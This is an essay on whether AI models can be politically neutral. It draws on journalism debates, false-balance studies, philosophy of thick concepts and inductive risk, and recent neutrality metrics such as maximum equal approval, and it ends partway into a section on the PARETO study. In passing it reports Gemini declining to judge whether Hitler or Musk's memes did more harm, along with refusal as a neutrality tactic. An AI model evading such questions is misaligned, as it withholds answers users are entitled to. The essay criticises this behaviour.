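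It also shows that the journalists' argument does not justify guessing. The *Globe* had good reason to go beyond the column because its reporters could find out more. An assistant that knew only what the columnist knew could not honestly have said who was lying. It should have said that the evidence was sealed, which is itself informative. The case for stating a conclusion is much stronger when the evidence is public and the assistant can weigh it.

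Baron and Lowery agree about evidence more than their quarrel suggests. In The New Republic's *The Blind Spots in Marty Baron's Case for Objectivity*, a critic accuses Baron of defending ideals that nobody attacks, when the complaints are about practice. Lowery, for example, complains that retired editors now call Donald Trump a racist and a liar, words they once kept their own reporters from using. Baron explains that before using "liar," a reporter has to establish that Trump knew the statement was false. That standard is reasonable, though an editor who never thinks it has been met can use it as an excuse to avoid the word.

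The journalists disagree about moral clarity. Baron objects that any side can claim it on issues such as abortion or the Middle East. "The Crusaders thought they had moral clarity, for God's sake," he said at Harvard, according to Harvard Gazette's *Warning for journalists* (2024). In the same talk, he said that journalists should advocate for democracy, tolerance and equal opportunity. An opponent of any of these could raise the same objection against him. Baron defends advocating for democracy on the grounds that a free press can't exist without it, but that argument doesn't cover tolerance or equal opportunity. His position is closer to that of OpenAI, which lists a few moral questions that an assistant should answer, than to a rule of never judging.

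### Whether verdicts cost trust

Baron also predicts that reporters who abandon objectivity will lose the public's trust and "be seen as activists and partisans", as he said in a speech covered in Brandeis University's *Defending objectivity in journalism*. Stephen Adler, a former editor-in-chief of Reuters who interviewed Baron at New York University, thinks journalists should point out misstatements but lose credibility when they appear to take sides. Crook (2023), in *News media lost trust when it lost objectivity*, scorns the idea that newspapers could regain trust by abandoning objectivity.

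These judgments come from experience rather than measurement, and Baron's account of distrust complicates them. He told the New York University audience that readers distrust a story mainly because it contradicts what they already believe. If he is right, a newspaper will lose some readers by reporting that vaccines are safe, however politely it does so, but he still wants it to report this.

In a survey described in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans read several AI assistants' answers to contentious political questions, including whether to abolish the death penalty, then said whether each answer was slanted and rated its quality. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to the answers that scored as unslanted. This supports Baron's prediction for questions that depend on values, the kind used in the survey. It isn't evidence of how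 people rate an assistant that plainly states what research has found on a factual question.

### How balance misleads about evidence

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) made the best-known count of it in *Balance as bias*. They searched for "global warming" in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002, found 3,543 news stories, and read a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming.

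| How the article covered the human contribution | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 179 | 52.65% |
| Gave both views but emphasised the human contribution | 120 | 35.29% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubt about it | 21 | 6.18% |
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 20 | 5.88% |

The Boykoffs compared this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They judged the articles in the second row closest to the science, so they weren't asking newspapers to leave the sceptics out. They defined bias as a gap between coverage and the scientific consensus, and found a statistically significant gap in every year from 1990 on.

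The count depends on what the scientific consensus was when each article appeared, and the Boykoffs treat that consensus as clear throughout. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC wrote that natural variability might account for much of the warming so far, and it did not find a "discernible" human influence until 1995. A balanced article was therefore a fairer summary of the science in 1990 than the same article would have been in 2002. This weakens the criticism of the early coverage but not of the later coverage, in which newspapers still gave equal attention to a view that had lost most of its support.

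A count of articles can't show what readers conclude from them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this in several experiments using the real opinions of film critics and economists. Every participant saw a table showing how many experts on a panel were for, against or undecided, such as how many critics had liked a film. A control group saw only the table. The other participants also read two short comments, one from an expert on each side, and were told that Koehler had selected them that way. He included topics with a strong consensus and topics that divided the panel, such as five films that most critics had praised and five that had split them.

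Although the comments added nothing to what the table showed about the panel, participants who read them saw less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between topics with and without a consensus. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on topics where the experts largely agreed. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that those who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

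Koehler did not test why this happens but suggests several reasons. One is that people find it hard to discount a vivid comment even when they know why someone selected it. Another is that two opposed comments may make readers think of opinion as split in two, which pulls their estimate towards the middle. He measured what people thought the experts believed, not people's own beliefs. Earlier experiments with news articles gave mixed results. In several, readers of balanced articles on the discredited link between vaccines and autism thought experts disagreed more. In another, on climate science, a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect.

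The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter gives both views and says where most experts stand. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR both adopted versions of it. Koehler's table was an ideal form of this remedy, with exact numbers, but it did not cancel the effect of the comments. The psychologists Megan Imundo and David Rapp had more encouraging results with climate change. They found that false balance can lead people to doubt the scientific consensus, and that it made no difference who voiced the contrarian view (Northwestern University, 2022). But Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* reports that participants gave less weight to climate change deniers when they also read a statement stressing how widely experts agree.

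The two results are compatible. Koehler found that adding opposing comments to a statement of the weight of evidence did harm, while Imundo and Rapp found that adding such a statement to opposing views helped. An assistant that presents both views should therefore say where the evidence lies. It would be better still not to give a lone dissenter equal space.

Koehler's participants misjudged the balance of opinion even with the exact figures in front of them. This counts against Sanger's proposal to give competing views roughly equal space.

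### Evidence and values in the same question

Suppose a voter asks an assistant for help deciding how to vote in a referendum to abolish the death penalty, and it returns four arguments for abolition and four against. The voter already knew that people disagree, and still doesn't know which arguments rest on claims that research supports. Some researchers who grade assistants treat such an answer as a fault, which they call verdict avoidance. Free Systems illustrates the worst of this habit with an exchange from February 2024, in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide.

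Baron's comparison with doctors helps show what the voter is missing. A doctor who listed the signs for and against cancer but declined to make a diagnosis would be failing the patient. A diagnosis is a judgment about evidence, but the doctor's training doesn't settle whether six more months of life are worth a painful treatment, because that also depends on the patient's values.

The false-balance argument was originally about evidence alone. The Boykoffs quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought that on political and social issues, giving both sides' most compelling arguments equal weight is "a fundamental check on biased reporting". He objected to applying the same rule to science. The Boykoffs went further and also examined how newspapers covered what to do about global warming. According to ScienceBlog, they classed 78% of that coverage as balanced between cautious and urgent action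 or between voluntary and mandatory measures. They counted this as bias too, because scientists were calling for immediate and mandatory action.

Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that reporting on the science was falsely balanced but objects that the Boykoffs conflate scientific findings with what ought to be done. The objection is right. Climate scientists can say how much warmer the world will get if emissions continue. But how much people should give up now to protect future generations, and who should pay, depends partly on what people owe one another, and knowing more about the atmosphere doesn't make someone an authority on that.

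The argument against false balance works because some people have checked evidence that the reader hasn't. Their agreement is a reason to believe them, and giving both sides equal space hides that agreement. No group has comparable authority on whether a murderer can deserve to die. Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers, and they may be right. But supporters and opponents of the death penalty don't agree on whose judgment to trust, so an assistant that announced an answer would be adding another opinion to the dispute.

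Some moral views do deserve unequal treatment. Listing points for and against slavery would be grotesque, and Gemini's answer about Hitler was absurd even though no experiment could refute it. But almost everyone accepts the verdict in those cases, so an assistant that gives one isn't taking a side between informed people. Lowery would reply that white editors once treated questions about racism as open when they should not have been, and the history of American newspapers supports him. His point shows that people can misjudge which questions are contested, but not that an assistant should rank the views on questions that are.

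The false-balance argument has some force even in disputes about values. One of Koehler's topics was films. Whether a film is good is a matter of taste, but how many critics liked it is a fact, and the paired comments made that fact less clear to people. An assistant that quotes one person on each side of a moral question can mislead people in the same way about how opinion divides. Descriptive framing is supposed to tell people who holds each view, so it would fail by its own standard.

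Moral arguments also often rest on factual claims, and an assistant can judge those claims without ranking the values. It could tell the voter that existing research doesn't show whether executions prevent murders, so it doesn't support people who favor executions only because they think they deter murder, or people who oppose them only because they think they don't. It could add that this research doesn't bear on whether the worst murderers deserve to die or whether the state should ever kill a prisoner.

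## The philosophical case that no description is free of values

Wikipedia's editors and most journalists assume that a writer can separate facts from values. An assistant makes the same assumption if it reports the research on deterrence and leaves the reader to decide what murderers deserve. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly. Some point to words such as "cruel", which describe and judge at once. Others argue that nobody can accept a factual claim without judging how bad a mistake would be, or that staying out of a moral dispute is itself a moral position. Some of these arguments are much easier for a neutral writer to answer than others.

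### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers now use the name Hume's Law for the claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, any valid argument for an evaluative conclusion, trivial cases aside, needs an evaluative premise, stated or unstated. For example, "Executions prevent murders" does not entail that Texas should execute prisoners. That conclusion needs a further premise, perhaps that a state should use any punishment that prevents murders, and an opponent can reject this premise while accepting that executions prevent murders.

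The gap between "is" and "ought" supports descriptive framing, because if an assistant keeps to "is" sentences, a reader can believe all of them and still take either side. But the gap is only logical, and a reader who hears only about wrongful convictions will probably move towards abolishing the death penalty, whether or not that conclusion follows.

In the middle of the twentieth century, Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare made a similar division within single words. They thought "good" and "wrong" mainly express an attitude for or against something, while words such as "courageous" combine an attitude with a description. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, give "Kraut" as the simplest case. The word means "German" and adds condemnation of Germans for being German. A writer who replaces it with "German" drops the insult without losing any information. If every loaded word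 worked like this, an assistant could write neutrally by replacing each one with a word for its descriptive part.

### Words that describe and judge at once

In many moral words, description and judgment are hard to separate. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for concepts such as courage and cruelty, in contrast to "thin" ones such as good and wrong. Whether a thick concept applies depends on the facts, but if it applies, it often gives someone a reason to act. Nobody can sensibly call a harmless act cruel just because they dislike it, and someone who calls an act cruel has normally condemned it.

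In 1958, Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to challenge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Suppose a guest causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Foot thought that anyone who accepted this description but denied that the guest was rude would be inconsistent, because of what "rude" means. But calling someone rude also criticises them. If she was right, a reader who accepts the plain description is committed to the criticism too, and an assistant that deletes "rude" hides the criticism without removing it.

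Hare replied that the same reasoning would justify ethnic slurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes his point with the word "lewd". By Foot's reasoning, anyone who agrees that a dance is an overt sexual display has to agree that it is lewd, and therefore bad in some way. But plenty of people would agree that it is a sexual display and see nothing wrong with it. Foot could answer that the word applies even if someone refuses to use it, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever anyone calls it. This may show that the dance is lewd, but it doesn't show that anyone has to disapprove of it, which is what her argument requires.

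John McDowell imagined a community with its own idea of some virtue, and an outsider trying to predict when its members will use the word for it. If the word were a description with approval added, the outsider could learn the description alone and apply the word correctly to new cases, without trying to understand why the community admires such people. McDowell thought this was impossible. He concluded that no value-free description covers exactly the same cases as the virtue word, so nobody can separate the description from the approval.

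The word "cruel" seems to support him. Dentists cause pain without being cruel, and a parent can be cruel to a child by saying nothing. People would struggle to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty.

Language models do not refute McDowell's argument, even though they can often predict what people will call cruel and may not care about cruelty at all. They learned to make these predictions from text in which people condemn cruelty, excuse it and argue about it, not from value-free descriptions alone.

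Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue that there is no sharp division between facts and values. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he gave the example of a historian who writes that a monarch was exceptionally cruel, or that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions. The historian is both explaining what happened and criticising the regime. An editor who struck out "cruelties" as mere opinion would remove part of the explanation.

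### Whether the two parts come apart

Simon Blackburn, who sides with Stevenson and Hare, argues that people need to separate a word's description from its judgment in order to criticise the word. His example is "cute", said of adult women. He thinks that men who use it are reacting with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object, a critic has to describe that appearance and then deny that it deserves admiration, and Blackburn doesn't see how anyone could do this if the description and the admiration were inseparable. He also noticed that the same word can express praise or criticism, since "frugal" is usually a compliment but is a criticism of someone whose job is to entertain guests.

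Elstein and Hurka agree with McDowell that an outsider couldn't predict the use of "courageous" from a description alone, but they reject his conclusion. They think the point refutes only the simplest analysis, in which a description alone determines what the word applies to, as it does for "Kraut". In their own analysis, the description limits what the word could apply to, and an evaluation determines which of those things it does apply to. Someone who calls a distribution of goods "just" is saying, roughly, that some feature of how it divides the goods makes it good, without saying which feature. An egalitarian thinks the feature is equality, while someone who believes in desert thinks it is a match between reward and merit. The two are disagreeing about one concept. Nobody can predict what either will call just without knowing what that person values, even though the analysis uses only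 "good" and a description.

They analyse one sense of "selfish" in the same way. A strict impartialist would say it is selfish to take 10 units of happiness for yourself when someone else could have had 11. A person who thinks people may favour themselves a little would disagree, but would still call it selfish to take 10 at the cost of someone else's 1,000. "Courageous" needs a second evaluation inside the description, because a courageous person risks harm for something worth more than the harm, and people disagree about which things are worth that much.

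In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Pekka Väyrynen argues that the evaluation isn't part of the meaning of a word like "lewd". On his view, people who call a show lewd normally take for granted that there is something bad about explicit sexual display, and listeners infer this from how people usually talk. *Thickness and Evaluation* (Eklund 2014) summarises Väyrynen's two main pieces of evidence. First, a speaker can set the judgment aside by saying that, whether or not Madonna's show is lewd, it isn't bad in any way distinctive of sexual display. Second, people who reject the prudish attitude behind "lewd" avoid the word even in denials and questions, such as "The show isn't lewd" or "Is the show lewd?" If "lewd" simply meant "sexual and therefore bad", they should be happy to deny that it applied.

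Eklund objects that this is a theory about words. Even if it is right, there may be features of the world that only people who share a certain moral outlook can pick out for themselves, and everyone else may just be copying how those people use the word.

Experiments have not settled whether the judgment in a word like "rude" is part of its meaning or only a hint. In *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Willemsen describes studies in which she and Kevin Reuter tested sentences where a speaker calls something rude and then denies saying anything negative. Participants found these more contradictory than taking back a mere hint, but less contradictory than denying what a word strictly means, so the results fitted neither view. The judgment was also harder to take back from negative words than from positive ones. In a further study, people saw little contradiction in calling an act cruel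 while denying that the person should have acted differently. Calling executions cruel may therefore commit a speaker more firmly to criticizing them than to supporting abolition.

### Rewriting "cruel" and "terrorist"

If Stevenson and Hare are right, an assistant can replace "cruel" with a phrase like "causes severe pain". McDowell's argument shows why this fails as a general rule, since the phrase also covers battlefield surgery without anaesthetic, which isn't cruel. "Terrorist" is no easier to replace. "Someone who kills civilians for political ends" would include a bomber crew attacking a city to force a surrender, whom many people who use the word would not call terrorists. If the assistant adds that terrorists don't work for a state, it sides with the governments that define the word that way.

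But a neutral writer seldom needs a value-free synonym for a thick word like "cruel". McDowell's outsider needs a rule that covers every cruel act, while an assistant answering a question about one execution only has to describe that execution. It can say which drugs the prison used, how long the prisoner took to die and what witnesses saw. It can also write that a group bombed a bus station, killed 12 people and promised more attacks until the government withdrew its troops, which the group's supporters and enemies can both accept as accurate. The concept of cruelty may well guide the choice of details, because someone who never worried about cruelty might not think to mention how long the prisoner took to die. Values therefore influence what a writer selects, but this is a different point from McDowell's.

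A question about a whole category is harder, because the assistant can't count last year's terrorist attacks, for example, without a definition. It should state which definition it is using and what that definition leaves out. Elstein and Hurka's analysis suggests how to find what the definition has to settle. People who use the word agree that it condemns political violence of some kind, but they disagree about which features make such violence especially wrong. The assistant can state what they agree on and then list the disputed features, such as whether the victims were soldiers and whether a state gave the orders.

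On Väyrynen's view, a writer could use "terrorist" neutrally by setting the judgment aside with a phrase such as "whether or not the attacks were justified". This would be a poor habit for an assistant because readers would have to notice the qualification and remember it for the rest of the answer, and Willemsen and Reuter's results suggest that they would find the condemnation hard to ignore.

Attribution works well for "cruel". Both sides of the death penalty debate think cruelty is bad but disagree about whether executions are cruel, and "opponents call the punishment cruel" leaves that question open. "Lewd" is different, because some people in the dispute reject the standard behind the word. If they hear that standard even in "The show isn't lewd", they may also hear it in "Critics called the show lewd".

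The best evidence on this concerns slurs. Bianca Cepollaro and two colleagues ran an experiment in which people rated the offensiveness of sentences that used a slur directly and of sentences that reported someone else's use of it. People found the reports less offensive, but still offensive. Slurs are an extreme case, and the experiment did not cover ordinary thick words, but it suggests that attributing a loaded word to someone else weakens it without making it harmless. When one side rejects the word itself, an assistant would do better to report the complaint in other terms, for example that critics thought the costumes showed too much.

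### How sure is sure enough

Another argument applies even to plain factual claims that contain no thick words. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments simply by accepting hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

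Wavell objected that this argument covers only applied science, where somebody will act on the result, and not research that aims only at knowledge. Isaac Levi similarly separated accepting a claim as true from acting on it. Neither objection helps an assistant much, because people ask it about medicines, votes and investments in order to act on the answers. So when it says flatly that a drug is safe, it has decided that the risk of being wrong is acceptable.

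Jeffrey's more useful proposal, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), was that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave other people to decide what to do with them. Many people will use the same hypothesis in different decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some decisions than in others, so no single level of certainty could suit them all. This applies even better to an assistant, which gives similar answers to a student writing an essay and to a legislator drafting a bill on executions. If it tells them how likely a claim is, each of them can apply their own standard.

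Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 70% probable has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 70%, and could be wrong about that too. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey using theories of how to model rational belief. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, sides with Rudner and completes his argument by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. Someone may find that they are about 70% confident without deciding anything, but publishing the number is a decision, and other people bear the consequences if it is wrong.

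Rudner and Steele are right that reporting a probability does not remove the value judgment, but it usually makes the judgment matter less. If the probability that a drug is safe is 65%, saying "about 70%" will mislead few people, while saying "the drug is safe" could mislead many.

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* recounts how philosophers had tried to keep values out of the justification of theories while allowing them into the choice of what to study. Her best-known example of why this fails is a test of dioxin on rats, in which pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer risks needless regulation, while not counting them risks letting people be poisoned. Such choices are already in the data by the time anyone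 calculates a probability. Douglas holds that values can help scientists decide how much evidence to demand but can't replace the evidence, so her argument doesn't permit scientists to believe whatever suits their politics.

Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* answers that scientists can avoid such choices by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. If the slides are doubtful, the pathologist can give a range. A sufficiently hedged finding can be as certain as the everyday facts that nobody questions. Betz's example is the IPCC, which attaches standard terms for likelihood and confidence to its findings. One critical response, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims for its readers. For example, somebody had to choose the 66% probability at which the IPCC starts to call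 an outcome "likely".

The US National Research Council's finding that existing studies don't settle the question of deterrence is a good example for Betz, because people on both sides can accept it. But hedging can also do harm, since an assistant that attached careful doubts to every statement about vaccines would frighten some parents out of vaccinating their children. Deciding how much doubt to mention therefore raises Rudner's question of which mistakes are worse.

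The values in that decision need not be the ones in dispute. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty could agree that an assistant should state a claim flatly only if it is at least 95% certain. Both could fairly resent a double standard, such as an assistant stating flatly that courts have executed innocent people when it would call equally strong evidence for deterrence inconclusive. Rudner could still object that a uniform threshold treats the two mistakes as equally bad, when one might lead to innocent prisoners being executed and the other to more people being murdered. He would be right that this is a value judgment, but the threshold favours neither side in advance, and anyone can check whether the assistant follows it. Dressel's *Inductive risk* describes value-freedom as an ideal that scientists should approach "as much as possible", and a writer can get closer to it even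 if nobody ever reaches it.

### Whether staying out of a dispute is a position

An assistant that answers a moral question by saying there is no right answer may seem to have taken no side. Dworkin (2011), a legal philosopher, argued in a talk on his book *Justice for Hedgehogs* that it has. He imagined four people discussing abortion:

- A says that abortion is always wrong.
- B says that it is sometimes a moral duty.
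- C says that it is the woman's decision and not a moral matter at all, because a fetus is like an appendix.
- D says that the other three are all mistaken, because there are no values in the universe and they are only venting their emotions.

D seems to take no side in the argument. Dworkin replied that if there are no moral duties, then nobody has a duty not to have an abortion, so D contradicts A and agrees with C that abortion is permitted. D's opinion is as much a moral opinion as the others, and needs a moral argument. People often support it by pointing out that cultures disagree about morality, but cultures also disagree about whether there is any moral truth, so by the same reasoning D's claim could not be true.

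When an assistant tells a user, "Abortion is a personal choice," it can mean that people have to make up their own minds about abortion, which an opponent of abortion could accept. It can also mean that each woman may decide whether to have one, which an opponent denies. A user who opposes abortion will probably hear the second meaning and conclude that the assistant has taken a side. "People disagree about whether the decision should be the woman's" avoids the ambiguity and is no harder to write.

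Otsuka (1996), commenting on an earlier paper by Dworkin, calls D's kind of scepticism "external" because it starts from non-moral premises. Defenders of external scepticism reply that D need not agree with C. An atheist who denies that God forbids eating pork isn't claiming that God allows it. Similarly, D can deny that abortion is morally forbidden without saying that it is morally permitted, because D thinks both claims rest on the same mistake. Lang lists Russ Shafer-Landau, Michael Smith and Daniel Star among Dworkin's critics, and Tormin also defends the sceptic in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*.

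The atheist comparison is a good reply to the charge that D's view is the same as C's, but it doesn't make D neutral. If a Muslim and a Christian disagree about eating pork, an atheist who tells them there is no God is taking part in the disagreement, because this tells both of them that they are wrong about something more important. An assistant that says moral questions have no right answers does the same to most people in the dispute, whichever philosopher is right about the logic.

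Declining to judge a question differs from denying that it has a right answer. Dworkin himself distinguished being uncertain about a question from claiming that it has no right answer, and thought that only the second needs a positive argument. An assistant that says "Here is what each side believes" expresses neither position. His argument therefore counts against saying "there's no right answer" or "it's a personal choice", which assistants can easily slip into, but not against descriptive framing itself.

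Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant says plainly that slavery is wrong but only describes the views on abortion. A user who notices both will gather that the assistant doesn't regard abortion as comparable to slavery. Some opponents of abortion think it is comparable, and to them, declining to say whether abortion is wrong is itself a judgment.

### Impossible but approachable

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply these doubts to AI most directly in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no assistant can fully achieve it. They argue that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, and that the political spectrum has no neutral point because moderates have a position too. Doing nothing, they add, favours whichever side is already stronger, and nobody can reliably tell whether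 an action was neutral, since intentions are hidden and consequences uncertain. They also give the technical reason that developers train models on text and ratings from people with political opinions. Another is that a model's answers vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

These arguments vary in strength. Patten's comparison with a country that stays out of its neighbours' quarrel answers the argument about tolerance, since a neutral party can have partisan reasons for being neutral. The point about moderates counts against an assistant that takes a middle position, but descriptive framing doesn't require taking one. The argument from inaction is better, though it concerns neutrality of effect, which Rawls gave up too. The most practical worry is random variation, because a user who gets a slanted answer gains nothing from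 the balanced answers other people got.

The paper's title sounds more defeatist than its conclusion. Fisher and colleagues quote Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, others to a whole system or to all the systems people use.

| Approximation | How it works | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer. | It frustrates users and may keep people from learning their rights. |
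| Avoidance | It gives a related fact without answering the question. | Stating the current school budget, for example, can look like endorsing it. |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views. | Someone has to decide what is reasonable, answers get long, and weak views can look as good as strong ones. |
| Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels it as biased. | The answer can still do harm. |
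| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whoever asks, and treats similar topics alike. | It can't tailor answers, and they may all share the same bias. |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own bias. | It can reinforce that bias and hide opposing views. |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases. | People can know about a bias and still be influenced. |
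| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases compete. | Users get contradictory answers, and some views may lack the money to compete. |

Of the methods that Fisher and colleagues rate, reasonable pluralism is the closest to descriptive framing. They rate each method for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's control, and none passes on all five. Reasonable pluralism fails on safety and clarity. They count refusal as fair, which is hard to reconcile with their own argument that inaction favours the stronger side. Reflective neutrality is hardly neutral. An assistant that argued for the death penalty to supporters and against it to opponents would please both, but it would not have treated the two views neutrally in either conversation.

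They also tested several models available in early 2025, which developers have since replaced. GPT-4o presented a range of reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. On universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views 68.8% of the time. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o did the labelling and human checkers agreed with it in only 75% of the cases they sampled. But differences as large as the one between GPT-4o and R1 are to be expected if neutrality comes in degrees.

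### From selecting to taking sides

Every description selects, but an omission makes a description partial only if the missing fact matters to the dispute and its absence favours someone. "Texas executed a man on Tuesday" leaves out the weather, the cost, the man's last words and the name of the person he killed. Leaving out the weather doesn't help either side of the death penalty debate, while leaving out the victim might. Critics of neutral writing often overlook this difference when they argue that every description is partial because it selects, and that no description is therefore more neutral than another.

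Some descriptions are also much more partial than others. "Texas murdered another man on Tuesday" takes a side in a way that "Texas executed a man on Tuesday" does not. "Executed" does make a killing sound official, but the killing was official, and abolitionists use the word too. If the two sentences were equally partial, there would be no reason to prefer either. Complaints like Lowery's, that "officer-involved shooting" is worse than saying that the police shot someone, depend on some descriptions being fairer than others.

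The argument from risk has the same limit. *The scope and force of epistemic risk* (2016) discusses one philosopher's worry that, if such risk is everywhere, pointing it out can't separate decisions that need an open discussion of values from those that involve no contentious values. The paper still maintains that all belief reflects values indirectly. Both points can be true. An assistant's statement that Austin is the capital of Texas may rest on some value judgment, but nobody in Texas politics has reason to dispute it.

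A description can be neutral in one dispute and partial in another. "Texas executed a man for murdering a police officer" favours neither side of the argument about capital punishment. But if the man's family maintains that he was innocent, the same wording favours the court's account over theirs. An assistant can avoid this by writing that a jury convicted him of the murder, but only if it knows that his guilt is disputed.

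The critics' case is strongest when a description leaves out people whom neither side represents. Most supporters and opponents of the death penalty agree that the state may imprison a murderer for life, so an assistant can describe their whole argument without mentioning anyone who wants to abolish prisons. A prison abolitionist could fairly call that description slanted. Adding a sentence about prison abolition would help, but no answer has room for everyone. The assistant therefore has to choose whose disagreement to include, and facts about the death penalty can't settle that choice.

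## The view that an answer is neutral when both sides approve of it

The fourth position holds that an answer is neutral only relative to the people who disagree, just as whether a café is a fair place to meet depends on where people are coming from. Finding out whether supporters and opponents of the death penalty accept the same answer doesn't require value-free words. Wales and Sanger also wanted text that both sides could agree on, but they relied on their own sense of what people would accept.

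### What the neutrality is for

Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley made this idea measurable in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He proposed that when someone asks about a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same for each side. He calls this maximum equal approval and describes it as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view.

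Stray considered simpler standards and rejected them. Truth isn't enough, because a writer can deceive people using only true facts. He also rejected requiring that an answer have no influence on anyone's opinion. A developer could probably train a model until talking to it left people's votes unchanged, but good arguments change minds, so the model would have to hide them, argue against them or lie. Stray thinks better facts and arguments should persuade people. His standard therefore allows a fair answer to move many readers towards abolishing the death penalty, as long as supporters of the death penalty also think the answer was fair.

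Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, trace this standard of neutrality to John Stuart Mill, Rawls and the practice of mediation. Mill thought people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", which is a reason for an answer to include both sides' best arguments. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society. Someone who didn't know which side of the death penalty debate they would be on would have no reason to want an answer that satisfied one side more than the other.

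The reason for seeking both sides' approval comes from mediation, where a mediator stays neutral to keep the trust of both parties. Stray and colleagues think one source of information that everyone trusts is better than several that are each trusted by a different rival group. They admit, though, that mediators with close ties to the conflict sometimes succeed. If trust is the goal, an assistant that openly took a side might do just as well, as long as people on the other side still trusted it. Stray and colleagues leave that possibility to future research.

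### Working out the neutral answer

Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that two sides give an answer y, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Formally, y is on the frontier if there is no answer y′ with s₁(y′) ≥ s₁(y) and s₂(y′) ≥ s₂(y) where at least one side's approval is strictly higher. The maximum equal approval answer, y*, is the answer on the frontier P with the smallest gap between the two scores:

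y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Here are invented scores for the four replies to "Should the death penalty be abolished?"

| Reply | Opponents | Supporters | Gap | Lower of the two | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (in favour of abolition) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Attributed description | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Comparison | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.66 | Yes |
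| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | No |

The refusal has no gap, but it is off the frontier because both sides prefer the comparison. Of the other three answers, the attributed description has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one.

This result is slightly odd, because choosing the comparison instead would raise opponents' approval by 0.10 and lower supporters' by only 0.01. Stray and colleagues also consider a maximin rule, which picks the answer with the highest approval from whichever side approves of it less, and this rule selects the comparison. In theory the two rules agree, because small changes of wording should shift approval only slightly. The frontier should therefore be nearly continuous and cross the line of equal approval at exactly one point, which both rules would pick. The rules can disagree only because researchers test just a handful of answers.

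Under this standard, the best available answer counts as neutral even if both sides dislike every answer. In the research proposal *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) counts this as an advantage because of the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. On a bitter enough issue, no answer will satisfy most people on both sides, but some answers will still be fairer than others. Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, but they could accept a standard that requires only the best available answer. The drawback is that an answer most people reject can still be called neutral.

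### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 divisive issues in the United States and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They chose questions about policy and values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

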